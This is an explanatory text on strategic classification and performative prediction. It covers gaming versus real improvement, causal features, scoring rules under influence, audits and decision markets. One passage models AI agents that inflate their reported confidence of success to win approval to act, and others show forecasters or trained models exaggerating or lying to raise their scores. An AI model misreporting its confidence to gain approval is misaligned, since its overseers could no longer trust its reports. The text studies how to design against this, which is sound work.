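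A teacher may be unable to induce several good actions together, even if she could induce each one separately. Suppose an hour of essay practice adds 3 to an essay mark, an hour of calculation practice adds 3 to a problem set mark, and an hour of memorising model answers adds 2 to both. The teacher can get students to practise essays by giving the essay most of the weight, or calculation by giving most of it to the problem set. But no weighting gets them to do both, because half an hour of each adds 1.5 to each mark, and memorising adds the same in only 45 minutes. With many desirable actions, finding the largest set that a rule can induce together is NP-hard. If there are only a few, the designer can check every combination.

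### Different students and repeated scores

The theorem covers one person, or a group who all convert effort into results at the same rates, and it assumes the designer knows those rates. In a real class, a rule that leads some students to study may lead others to cheat. If the marks are weighted equally, a student who gains 2 on each mark by studying will study, but one who gains only 1.2 on each can gain 1.5 overall by cheating.

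Students may also need different rules. Suppose studying adds 2 points to both the test and homework marks for everyone, but one student gains 5 from cheating on the test and 3 from copying homework, while another gains 3 from cheating and 5 from copying. The first will study only if the test counts for between 33 and 40 percent of the grade, and the second only if it counts for between 60 and 67 percent, so no single grading scheme gets both to study.

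Repeated scoring can make improvement easier to induce, because an improvement may last. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) studies people who can move up or down through a series of levels. If a unit of improvement costs c⁺ and a unit of gaming costs c⁻, nobody will choose to improve when

(1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻.

The factors β and γ, both below 1, represent how much people value the future and how much of an improvement they keep from one round to the next. Suppose that in a single round improvement costs 3 and gaming costs 2. If both factors are 0.8, the long-run cost of improvement falls to 1.08, and a well-designed set of levels may lead people to improve. If both are 0.5, the cost is 2.25 and no set of levels can do so. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) likewise finds that a sequence of decisions can lead people to improve in the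 long run even if gaming always costs less at first.

### Which features cause the outcome?

Kleinberg and Raghavan's teacher knows that studying is the action to encourage. An employer who looks at job applicants' contributions to open-source software may not know whether contributing is worth encouraging. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) explain in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may contribute more. Past data would show the same correlation either way, but rewarding contributions improves applicants' skills only in the first case.

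They define the improvement that a rule f induces as

I(f) = average outcome after people respond to f − average outcome before.

Miller and colleagues count a rule as inducing improvement if I(f) is positive, and as inducing gaming otherwise. Calculating I(f) requires working out how people's skills would change if they changed their features, which is a question about cause and effect. Intuition can be a poor guide. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding punctuality may not make workers more productive, even though it sounds as if it should.

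They also prove that finding a rule that induces improvement requires knowing what causes what. Suppose a procedure could always find such a rule or correctly report that none exists. A researcher could give it the data on skills and contributions and specify that applicants can change only their contributions. If it found a rule, contributions must affect skill, and if it found none, skill must affect contributions. By repeating this for every pair of directly linked variables, the researcher could work out the direction of every link, which observational data alone generally cannot reveal. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect. Designing good incentives is still possible, because experiments can answer causal questions that past data cannot.

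A score can reward real improvement even when its features don't cause the outcome. Test marks don't cause learning, but a score that gives them the right weights can still make students study. Miller and colleagues give a similar example in which a score depends only on a symptom of quality. People still improve the quality itself if working on both together takes less effort than faking the symptom alone.

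Rewarding something that causes the desired outcome can also backfire. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) describes a hypothetical car insurer that can see whether customers own a car or have a motorcycle licence, but not how carefully they drive. Learning to ride a motorcycle adds 1 to a customer's safety by teaching them how motorcyclists behave, but it also gives them a taste for thrills, which subtracts 2. Buying a new car adds 2 because customers drive more carefully to protect it, although owning a car has no effect in itself. An insurer that wants safer drivers should therefore reward car ownership rather than the motorcycle licence.

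### When accuracy and improvement conflict

Suppose minivan drivers make fewer insurance claims because many of them are cautious parents. Of an insurer's 100 customers, 50 drive minivans and have expected claims of $400 a year each, while the other 50 have expected claims of $600 each. If the insurer charges $600 a year with a $200 discount for minivans, every premium matches the customer's expected claims. If 10 of the others then buy minivans to get the discount, the insurer undercharges each of them by $200 because they drive no more safely than before.

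The insurer might still keep the discount if it cares only about accuracy. With those 10 buyers, the mean squared error of the premiums is 4,000. Without the discount, everybody would pay $500, every premium would be wrong by $100, and the error would be 10,000. The two errors are equal only when 25 customers switch. A rule chosen for accuracy can therefore include a feature that rewards useless behaviour, as long as few people respond to it. As the previous section showed, the most accurate rule may give such a feature less weight instead of removing it.

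Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, show when a designer can drop non-causal features without losing accuracy. Suppose borrowers from well-off families can repay a loan if they earn at least $30,000, while others need $50,000, and the bank cannot see family background. A $50,000 threshold classifies every borrower correctly if everyone who earns at least $30,000 is willing and able to raise their income to $50,000, because then the only people who fall short are those who would have defaulted. But if people can raise their incomes by only $10,000, the bank will turn away some borrowers from well-off families who would have repaid. A feature that carries information about family background would then improve accuracy, even if the feature itself has no effect on repayment.

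Góis and colleagues also find that borrowers can be better off under a bank that anticipates their responses, once borrowers count the long-term cost of gaming their way into loans they can't repay. They tested their theory only on synthetic data, so their results don't show how often real borrowers can improve enough for this finding to apply.

Real improvement also changes where a college should set its admission bar. In the previous section, the college with 1,000 applicants needed a bar of 5.5 because applicants, who were qualified at a score of 5, could raise their scores by half a point through gaming. If a higher score instead means that the applicant has learned more, any bar from 5 to 5.5 is perfectly accurate, because everyone who reaches it is qualified by the time they are accepted.

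| Bar | Mistakes | Applicants who become qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 50 |
| 5.25 | 0 | 25 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 0 |

These bars are all equally accurate, but the lowest one leads the most people to improve. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, analyse the more realistic case in which a higher score makes an applicant more likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee it. For a single feature, they prove that the most accurate bar is at or between the one that ignores people's responses and the one that treats every response as gaming. They assume that applicants who raise their scores then do as well as those who had the higher scores all along. This takes for granted that raising the score causes the better outcome, which would be false for the minivan buyers.

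### Learning from people's responses

A designer who doesn't know what causes the outcome can try different rules and compare the outcomes. Shavit and colleagues' algorithm begins with a round in which no feature earns a reward and records the average outcome. It then rewards each feature separately and records how much the average changes. This takes d + 1 rounds for d features, but the designer can instead test all the rules at once on different groups of people.

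In the insurance example, average safety would rise by 2 if the insurer rewarded car ownership, stay the same if it rewarded minivans, and fall by 1 if it rewarded motorcycle licences. For a given overall strength of incentives, the rule that improves safety most has weights proportional to these changes (2, 0 and −1). The insurer can find this rule without knowing what actions customers can take or which hidden traits those actions affect.

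The designer needs a different method to learn each feature's own effect on college grades. Applicants from privileged backgrounds may have both higher SAT scores and higher college grades, so a simple comparison of applicants would attribute some of the effect of background to the SAT. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by comparing admissions rules. Suppose that giving school grades more weight raises applicants' school grades by 0.4 points and later raises their college grades by 0.2. Each extra point of school grades then adds 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 points to college grades. If giving the SAT more weight raises SAT scores but leaves college grades unchanged, higher SAT scores have no effect on college grades. When several features change together, two-stage least squares, a standard technique, separates their effects.

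This method works only if the rule changes the features, the rule affects outcomes only through those features, and the designer chooses it independently of applicants' backgrounds. The insurance example breaks the second condition, because learning to ride also makes customers more reckless. The method would estimate the effect of a motorcycle licence as −1, although the licence itself adds 1. The estimate still correctly predicts what happens if the insurer rewards licences.

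Harris and colleagues tested the method on data modelled on the records of 1,000 students. They simulated the applicants' backgrounds and responses, and set the true effect of SAT scores on college grades to zero. Ordinary regression estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised grades by about 0.05 points, while their method converged on zero. Because the researchers chose the true effect themselves, the test is a check of the statistical method and not evidence about the real SAT.

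Other work needs either fewer experiments or fewer assumptions about hidden factors, but not both. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) also uses people's responses to discover which features matter. Shavit and colleagues explain that ordinary retraining eventually finds the true effects in that paper's setting. But Harris and colleagues point out that the setting has no hidden factor that affects both features and outcomes.

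Both Shavit's and Harris's methods assume that outcomes depend linearly on features, that people know the rule and respond rationally, and that the burden of effort grows with its square. They also assume that the designer sees everyone's outcome, but a college never sees the college grades of applicants it rejects. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that such methods have been limited to numerical scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. Shavit and colleagues add that predictions get worse while the designer experiments, and that their approach is better suited to outcomes that arrive quickly, such as short-term loan repayment, than to long-term career success.

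A convincing field test would have to vary the rewards at random, as the Kenyan phone experiment did, but also follow people long enough to see whether the outcome itself improved.

### When people misread the rule

A rule that would reward improvement can fail if people are unsure what it rewards. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, study people who have only a rough idea of how much each feature affects their score. In a simple case where every feature is equally costly to change and the uncertainties are independent, the effort they put into a feature is proportional to

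μ/(k₁ + k₂σ²),

where μ is the effect they expect it to have on their score and σ² is the variance of that estimate. The positive constants k₁ and k₂ depend partly on how sure people want to be of passing.

In the paper's heart disease example, a better diet and cholesterol-lowering drugs (statins) can both reduce a patient's risk, so neither is gaming, but a doctor may prefer diet because statins can have side effects. Suppose patients expect diet to improve their score by 2 with a variance of 3, and statins to improve it by 1 with no uncertainty. If k₁ and k₂ are both 1, they put twice as much effort into getting statins as into changing their diet. If the doctor could explain exactly how much diet counts, they would put twice as much effort into diet as into statins, even though the score would be calculated the same way.

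## Does paying for accuracy make a forecaster honest?

A proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty once a forecast can affect the outcome, because the forecaster can earn more by making the outcome easier to predict.

Treating each report as a bet shows why this pays. Under the Brier score, a report of 0.6 brings a penalty of 0.16 if the student passes and 0.36 if the student fails. A report of 0.9 brings a penalty of 0.01 after a pass and 0.81 after a fail. The expected payment from any one bet is a straight line when plotted against the chance of a pass, and an honest forecaster picks the line that is highest at the chance she believes in. The upper edge of many such lines is a curve that bends upwards, so an honest forecaster expects to earn more at one or both ends of the scale than in the middle. Under the Brier score she expects to earn more at both ends, because her expected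 penalty is 0.25 when the chance of a pass is 0.5 but only 0.09 when it is 0.1 or 0.9.

Choosing another proper rule can't remove this bend, because the bend gives an honest report a higher expected score than a dishonest one. If the edge were straight between 0.6 and 0.7, the same bet would be best for both beliefs, and a forecaster who believed one figure could report the other without lowering their expected score.

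### A small exaggeration

In the earlier student example, where the reaction function had a slope of 0.5, the best announcement was 1.0. Weaker influence leads to a smaller lie. Suppose the fixed point is still 0.6 but the slope is only 0.25, so that r(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p. The expected Brier loss is then

0.45 − 0.65p + 0.5p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.65. That report makes the true chance 0.6125, so it is wrong by 0.0375, yet the loss falls from 0.24 to 0.23875.

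Even very weak influence makes a small lie worthwhile. Raising the report from 0.6 by d changes the loss by 0.5d² − 0.05d. When d is small, the squared term is much smaller than the linear term, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating. If the fixed point were 0.4, the best report would be 0.35. The incentive to lie disappears only when the fixed point is exactly 0.5, because a small push in either direction then barely changes how uncertain the outcome is.

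The gain in this example is about half a percent of the loss, and the forecaster has to know the reaction function to get it. A human forecaster with a reputation to protect might not try for it.

### How large can the error get?

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work out the general case. They count a report as honest if it is a fixed point. Let G(q) be the expected payment to an honest forecaster who believes the chance is q. With two possible outcomes, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 must satisfy

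p − r(p) = r′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

The left side is the error in the report. On the right, r′ is the slope of the reaction function, G′ is the slope of the payment curve and G″ is its curvature. A steeper payment curve increases the forecaster's reward for moving the outcome, and stronger curvature increases the penalty for inaccuracy. For the Brier score, G′/G″ is p − 0.5, so the error in the mild example is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375.

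The error is zero only if the report has no influence at that point or the payment curve is flat there, and either would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a smooth enough distribution, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

The same formula limits the damage. If L is the steepest slope of the reaction function, the error is at most

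L × (largest size of G′)/(smallest G″).

Under the Brier score, the best report can differ from the true chance by at most half of L, or 0.125 when L is 0.25. Some cases reach this limit. For example, with a fixed point of 0.833 and a slope of 0.25, the best report is 1, but the true chance is then only 0.875.

The logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, has a limit of about 0.22L. In the case just described, it would lead to a report of 0.90 and a true chance of 0.85. It hardly helps in the mild example, where the best report is still about 0.646. Its advantage comes at probabilities near 0 and 1, because its penalty for false certainty is unbounded.

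If several forecasts would each prove correct once published, the scoring rule also affects which one the forecaster prefers. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that forecasts the chance of a bank run. Because readers react to the forecast, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct if published. Under the Brier score, 0.1 and 0.9 score equally well and 0.6 scores worse. But in this example the forecaster does better still by announcing that a run is certain, which makes it about 95 percent likely. The expected loss is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 0.1, which would probably have saved the bank.

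### A rule that almost restores honesty

For questions with two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a payment curve whose curvature is large compared with its slope everywhere. An exponential curve with G′(p) = e^(Kp) and a large K has this property. G′/G″ is then 1/K at every report, so the error is the slope of the reaction function divided by K. With K = 25, the forecaster in the mild example would report 0.613 and the true chance would be 0.603.

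The drawback is that the stakes vary enormously. The penalty for misreporting by a given amount is proportional to e^(Kq), where q is the true chance. With K = 25, a mistake that costs one cent when the chance is 0.1 costs almost $5 million when it is 0.9. No designer could pay a person on those terms. Oesterheld and colleagues add that a model trained with such a rule may become much worse at predicting probabilities in the low-stakes part of the scale. They also prove that for any rule that guarantees small errors, the variation in stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, so choosing a different formula won't solve the problem.

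The exponential rule also gives the forecaster a strong preference between fixed points. In the bank example, the forecaster would prefer a forecast close to 0.9 under one version of the rule, and one close to 0.1 under its mirror image, which attaches the high stakes to the bank's survival. A designer who knows in advance which outcome is better can choose the version that favours it, but she should expect the forecaster to try to influence the outcome.

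With three or more outcomes, even this option is unavailable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strength of influence, there is some level of error that no proper scoring rule can prevent. When influence is weak, that level shrinks in proportion to the influence.

The reason is geometric. A forecast over two outcomes is a point on a line, so a forecaster can only err up or down, but with three outcomes it is a point in a triangle, and the forecaster can also move sideways, along a contour on which all honest reports earn the same. To punish sideways lies heavily enough, the direction in which the payment rises fastest would have to turn sharply all along the contour. The proof shows that every rule has a stretch of contour too straight for this, and that for some reaction function, moving sideways along that stretch pushes the true probabilities towards outcomes that pay more.

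To see how large the errors might be in less carefully chosen cases, the researchers generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions with five possible outcomes and looked for the best report under the Brier score for each. They dropped 52 runs that took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.100, equivalent to wrongly moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The median was 0.076, and a quarter of the cases exceeded 0.138. Errors tended to be larger when the forecaster had more influence (a correlation of 0.31) and when the fixed point was further from equal probabilities for all five outcomes (0.41).

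Substantial errors can arise without a specially built counterexample, but these numbers are not estimates for any real audience. The random functions also gave the forecaster a lot of power, since in an average case changing the report could move the true probabilities by more than half the size of that change.

### Forecasters who take the outcome as given

A forecaster has no reason to exaggerate if she ignores the effect of her report, as a school does when it retrains its tool on past data. Oesterheld and colleagues show that no-regret learning also leads to honest reports if the designer defines regret suitably.

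Regret is the gap between a forecaster's total score and the score of the best rival. Suppose the school's tool announces 0.65 to every class in the mild example. A rival who reports 0.6125 for the same students, after they have read the tool's figure, has an expected loss 0.0014 lower each time, so the tool's regret keeps growing. An announcement of 0.6 has a higher loss than 0.65 but no expected regret, because no rival could have better predicted the students who read it. Under mild conditions, regret per forecast shrinks to zero exactly when the average error does.

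If the designer instead credited rivals with the outcomes their own reports would have caused, a tool that announced 0.6 would have regret against a rival that announced 0.65. A forecaster with no regret in the first sense may also settle on a bad fixed point, such as the forecast of 0.9 for the bank. It is harder to tell whether a model trained this way has no stake in the effects of its forecasts, because later training or selection can again reward it for steering outcomes.

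Markets can also make forecasters nearly honest by dividing influence among them, as happened with the competing school tools. In the researchers' simplified market, the public forecast is an average of the traders' reports, weighted by each trader's capital, and every trader earns a proper score. A trader who supplies a tenth of the capital has a tenth of the influence, so the right side of the error formula shrinks to a tenth of its size. With ten equal traders in the mild example, each would report about 0.603 and the true chance would be 0.601.

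If one trader is very rich, the market forecast may be quite inaccurate because that trader's report dominates the average, though the small traders will still report the true chance almost exactly. Oesterheld and colleagues note that readers would then do better to look at the small traders' reports than at the market price, at least until everyone did so and the small traders became influential. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* instead has forecasters compete directly in a zero-sum contest over a decision maker's choice.

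### Adding audits

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds a fine for misreporting. An investigator who suspects that a bank has misstated an important economic figure, for example, might be able to subpoena its documents. In the model, larger lies are more likely to come to light. If the expected fine is k times the squared distance between the report and the honest figure, the best report in the mild example is

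0.6 + 0.05/(1 + 2k).

This is 0.65 without audits, 0.61 with k = 2 and 0.602 with k = 12. It never reaches 0.6, because the fine for a very small lie is smaller than the gain from influence. Chan proves that no fine of this kind, however large, can make honesty optimal under a strictly proper rule, unless the honest figure is 0, 0.5 or 1.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee instead of paying for accuracy, while keeping the same audits. The report then affects only the expected fine, so the best report is exactly 0.6. This may suit an expert on a salary. But the auditor must be able to tell how far a report is from the honest figure, and an auditor who can do that already knows much of what the designer wanted to find out. Chan acknowledges this, and adds that an inaccurate forecast can look as plausible as an accurate one and that it isn't clear how anyone would fine an algorithm.

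Whether forecasters exaggerate or understate a favourite's chances depends on how people react to the forecast. Chan also models an election in which a candidate's supporters stay at home if the forecast makes victory look certain, which pulls the result back towards even odds. Forecasters then understate the favourite's chances. Chan's simulations compare the Brier score, the logarithmic rule and a third proper rule, and the rule that produces the most honest forecasts varies with people's reactions and the true probability. A designer who doesn't know how people will react therefore can't pick that rule in advance.

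### Forecasters who can act on the event

A software engineer who forecasts whether a product will launch on time can also delay the launch. Under the Brier score, the engineer can report a 0% chance of an on-time launch, sabotage the product and get a perfect score. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, study payments that avoid this. They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it never gives forecasters a reason to harm whoever is paying for the forecast.

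A simple example is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 if the launch succeeds. An honest engineer who believes the chance of success is q then expects to earn

q − q(1 − q) = q².

This rises with q, so the engineer loses by reducing the chance of success. The same is true after the engineer has reported, since a launch always pays at least as much as a failure. The rule remains proper because the bonus doesn't depend on the report.

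Removing the incentive to sabotage is expensive when there are many forecasters. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as one that ignores the problem. A common prediction market design pays each trader only for the change she makes to the forecast, so the total cost doesn't grow with the number of traders. But a trader who lowers the forecast probability of a successful launch profits if the launch fails. If any of 50 engineers could ruin the product, each needs a personal stake in its success, so the total cost grows with the number of engineers.

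The bonus also doesn't make forecasters honest when the announcement changes the outcome. Suppose the school pays the tool's owner a Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for each student who passes. In the mild example, the owner's best announcement rises from 0.65 to 0.9, and the true chance becomes 0.675. The school gets a higher pass rate, but the error is six times as large as before. The bonus gives the owner a reason to raise the pass rate, and exaggerating is the only way to do it.

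The temptation can be large on public prediction markets. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) reports on a soldier facing charges over bets on the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The bets allegedly turned $33,000 into more than $400,000. The allegation is that the soldier profited from the event, not that the bets helped cause it, so the case is evidence of how much a well-placed trader could gain, but only indirect evidence of the danger that Shi and colleagues describe.

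Another remedy is to bet only on things that traders can't control. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) describes weather markets on the trading platform Kalshi, which now settles some of them with an outside company's data. Trading in its climate and weather category is on pace to reach $1.1 billion a year. Weather contracts leave little room for sabotage, but a company can't use them to predict whether its own product will launch on time.

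### Forecasters who want a particular decision

Some forecasters can't affect the event but care about what someone will do with the forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, for the chance of rain.

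Suppose the mayor chooses the hall if the forecast chance of rain is 0.5 or higher. She deducts $100 times the squared error from the forecaster's fee, and the forecaster gets a $5 kickback if she chooses the hall. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.4 can report 0.5, which raises the expected deduction by $1 but earns the $5 kickback. The forecaster profits from lying whenever their belief is between about 0.28 and 0.5.

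The mayor can fix this by deducting another $5 from the fee whenever she chooses the hall. The forecaster then gains nothing from the choice of venue, so only accuracy affects the payoff. Boutilier proves that a payment keeps such a forecaster honest if and only if it equals a proper scoring rule minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision taken. The mayor doesn't have to reveal her cutoff in advance, as long as she promises to make the deduction. If she keeps the cutoff secret but makes no deduction, the forecaster is less tempted to misreport but can still guess the cutoff.

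However, the forecaster might refuse to take part. If she thinks the mayor will choose the hall anyway without a forecast, she may prefer to keep quiet and take the kickback. To guarantee a forecast, the mayor may need to raise the basic fee by the most the forecaster could gain from one decision over another. It is usually cheaper to ask someone who has no stake in the decision, or who wants what the mayor wants.

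The mayor may also not know the size of the kickback, but Boutilier shows that a rough idea is often enough. If the mayor knows the forecaster's benefit from each decision to within $1 and always deducts the midpoint of the possible range, the forecaster can gain at most $1 by lying. With the fee above, she will then misreport by at most 0.1, because a larger error would cost her more than $1. She can therefore change the decision only when her true belief is within 0.1 of the cutoff, where a wrong choice does the mayor little harm. Boutilier suggests making the scoring rule especially strict around the cutoff to reduce the loss further.

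This example is simple because the choice of venue doesn't affect the rain. If the decision did affect the outcome, the mayor would need a separate forecast for each option. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) addresses this problem.

### Reports that also buy approval

Deducting a forecaster's benefit is impossible if the benefit isn't money or if someone else sets the scoring rule. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse this situation, with AI agents as a leading example. An agent reports its confidence that an action will succeed. A fixed scoring rule rewards accurate confidence, and the designer uses the same report to decide whether to let the agent act. The agent values approval for its own sake, so it earns

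(value of approval) × (chance of approval) − (r − p)²,

where p is the true chance of success, r is the reported one, and the last term is the expected Brier cost of misreporting.

In the running example, the designer wants to approve actions with at least a 0.4 chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent. If the designer approves every report of 0.4 or more, an agent with a true chance of only 0.1 can report 0.4 and lose just 0.3² = 0.09 in expected payment for accuracy. Agents with a true chance between 0.1 and 0.4 will therefore exaggerate and get approval.

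Raising the threshold to 0.7 fixes this. An agent whose true chance is exactly 0.4 gains as much as it loses by reporting 0.7, and an agent with a lower chance loses more than it gains.

| True chance of success | Report and decision, bar at 0.4 | Report and decision, bar at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05, refused | 0.05, refused |
| 0.20 | 0.40, approved | 0.20, refused |
| 0.50 | 0.50, approved | 0.70, approved |
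| 0.80 | 0.80, approved | 0.80, approved |

The college in the earlier example used the same method when it raised its admission bar from 5 to 5.5. Here the penalty for pretending comes from the scoring rule. The designer needs to know only the break-even point, the scoring rule and how much approval is worth to an agent, not how many agents are good or bad.

The higher bar produces the right decisions but not honest reports. Every agent with a true chance between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7, so later readers of the reports can't tell these agents apart. If the designer could charge for approval, as in Boutilier's remedy, the reports would also be honest, but the designer would approve the same agents.

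Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this conflict is unavoidable as long as perfect screening is possible. A designer could keep the reports informative by making the chance of approval equal to the reported confidence. Each agent would then exaggerate by 0.045, except near the top of the scale, and readers could subtract that amount. But an agent with a true chance of 0.2 would get approval about a quarter of the time. No rule whose chance of approval rises in a straight line with reported confidence can refuse all the bad agents and accept all the good ones, so the designer's best rule always distorts the reports.

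The chance of approval must rise steeply with the report, but the designer doesn't need a sharp cutoff. In the example, raising the report by one percentage point must, at some level of the report, raise the chance of approval by at least 6.7 points. A gentler rule leads to some wrong decisions, but the loss is small if the rule is nearly steep enough, since halving the shortfall in steepness cuts the loss to roughly an eighth.

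The method fails if agents value approval too much. An agent with a true chance of 0.4 loses only 0.6² = 0.36 even by claiming certainty. If approval is worth more than that, some agents below the break-even point will claim certainty, and no bar for approval can exclude them while admitting those above it.

The model also assumes that the designer can score every report, including those that lead to a refusal. In practice, nobody may learn whether a refused action would have succeeded. An agent could then escape a bad score by reporting a figure low enough to guarantee refusal, and 0.7 would no longer be the right bar.

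## How can a decision maker get honest forecasts it will act on?

In the earlier tutoring example, the school had no correct figure to announce, because the forecast determined whether the student got a tutor. The school can avoid this problem by asking for two numbers, the chance of passing with a tutor (0.8) and the chance without one (0.4). Both stay correct whatever the school does next.

A conditional forecast is a set of forecasts, one for each action the decision maker might take. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes one when it predicts global temperatures under several pollution scenarios. A conditional forecast also solves the Covid-19 problem that Boeken and colleagues describe, in which a warning led to social distancing and so proved false. The forecaster can say that cases will be high without distancing and low with it, and policymakers can then act on the warning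 without making the forecast wrong.

This works only if the action carries all of the forecast's influence:

P(outcome | action, forecast) = P(outcome | action).

Once you know which action the decision maker took, the forecast must give you no further information about the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that without this condition, a designer who knows only which variables affect which cannot be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists.

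The condition can fail in two ways. First, the forecast can affect the result directly, since a student who reads that the chance of passing without a tutor is 0.4 may lose heart. To deal with this, the school could keep the figure from students, or treat "tutor, and tell the student" and "tutor, and say nothing" as separate actions. Second, the decision can depend on hidden information, as when a teacher assigns tutors partly by the forecast and partly by a private impression of each student. A student who gets a tutor despite a good forecast is then probably one the teacher is worried about, so the pass rate among tutored students depends on what the forecast was.

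The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish. If the forecaster predicts a disappointing meal, the diner may order something cheap, which makes the prediction come true.

Conditional forecasts also help with retraining. In the tutoring example, the school's single forecast alternated between 0.8 and 0.4 forever as the school retrained it. If the school predicts separately for students with and without tutors, the two forecasts settle once it has enough data on both groups.

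### A lie that nobody can check

When the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each action, the report no longer changes the correct answers, but it can still change which answer gets tested. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a project manager choosing between two developers. Suppose developer A would finish on time with probability 0.5 and developer B with probability 0.25. The manager hires whoever has the better forecast and pays the forecaster by the Brier score for that developer. The probabilities come from an example that Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2010, which Boeken and colleagues adapt to the Brier score.

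| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Developer hired | True chance of finishing on time | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | 0.25 | −0.19 |

The lie halves the chance that the project finishes on time, and the forecaster earns more. The manager's records won't reveal the lie, because the forecast for B is exactly right and nobody finds out how A would have done. Under the Brier score, the forecaster is tempted to lie this way whenever the worse option's chance of success is further from one half than the better option's.

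Hudson describes an intensive care unit where the same incentive could lead to deaths. Some patients have a 90 percent chance of dying, which extra care would reduce to 20 percent. Whether they die is easier to predict without the extra care, so the forecaster does best by reporting a 90 percent risk of death without it and an even higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the forecast of 90 percent is correct.

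Suppose a single forecaster advises a decision maker who always takes the action with the best forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can then always make honesty the forecaster's best strategy and also strictly punish lies about the action taken. The decision maker therefore can't be sure of choosing the best action.

For a designer who knows nothing about how forecasts lead to actions, Boeken and colleagues prove more broadly that no ordinary proper scoring rule works for every possible decision process, even if every action always has some chance of being chosen. They imagine a decision maker who usually picks the hard-to-predict action when the forecast is nearly correct and the easy-to-predict one when it isn't, so the forecaster gains by being wrong.

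### Choosing at random

One way round the impossibility result is for the manager to give up always hiring the favourite. Chen and colleagues have her leave some chance of hiring each developer and divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the choice she actually made. If dₐ is the probability of choosing action a and sₐ is the expected score of the forecast for it, the forecaster expects to earn

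sum over actions of dₐ × (sₐ/dₐ) = sum over actions of sₐ.

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them and does best by being honest about every action.

Suppose the manager hires the favourite 90 percent of the time and the other developer 10 percent. Without the division, an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.244 and one who reports 0.2 for A expects −0.203, so lying still gives the better expected score. With the division, the honest forecaster expects −0.4375 and the dishonest one expects −0.5275. The difference of 0.09 is the squared error in the dishonest forecast for A, which the manager now has a chance to test.

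Chen and colleagues developed this method for decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. Traders bet on what would happen under each action, the decision maker acts on the final prices, and bets on the other actions are void. Suppose the market gives A a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and B an 80 percent chance, while a trader believes the right figures are 70 and 80. Correcting A's price earns the trader nothing if the manager hires B. But if the trader also pushes B's price below 70 percent, the manager hires A and the trader profits from the correction. Dividing by the probabilities removes the incentive to misprice B, although a trader who trades more than once may still mislead others early and profit from their mistakes later.

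People used to ordinary trading may find scores awkward. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) therefore design contracts that create the same incentives as scores. When the manager has a 0.1 probability of hiring B, a contract on B pays $10 if she hires B and B finishes on time. At a forecast of 0.25, the contract costs 25 cents. Traders pay in advance, so they can't lose more than they spent.

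Chen and colleagues also prove that a forecaster can have a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen. Hiring B a tenth of the time lowers the average chance of finishing on time from 0.5 to 0.475. The manager can make this drop smaller by hiring B only one time in a hundred, but she must then multiply the score for B by 100. Her worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability of hiring B approaches zero.

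Hudson doubts that people could commit to taking terrible actions at random, or that they would know the exact probabilities of taking them. A hospital could hardly deny a patient a life-saving treatment just to give its forecaster an incentive to be honest. A machine-learning model would also need an enormous amount of training data to learn from actions that almost never happen.

### Sharing the gains

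Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) drop the requirement that the payment treat all outcomes alike. They pay the forecaster a fixed share of the outcome's value to the decision maker. If finishing on time is worth 1 to the manager and finishing late is worth 0, steering her towards B cuts the expected value from 0.5 to 0.25, which also lowers the forecaster's expected payment.

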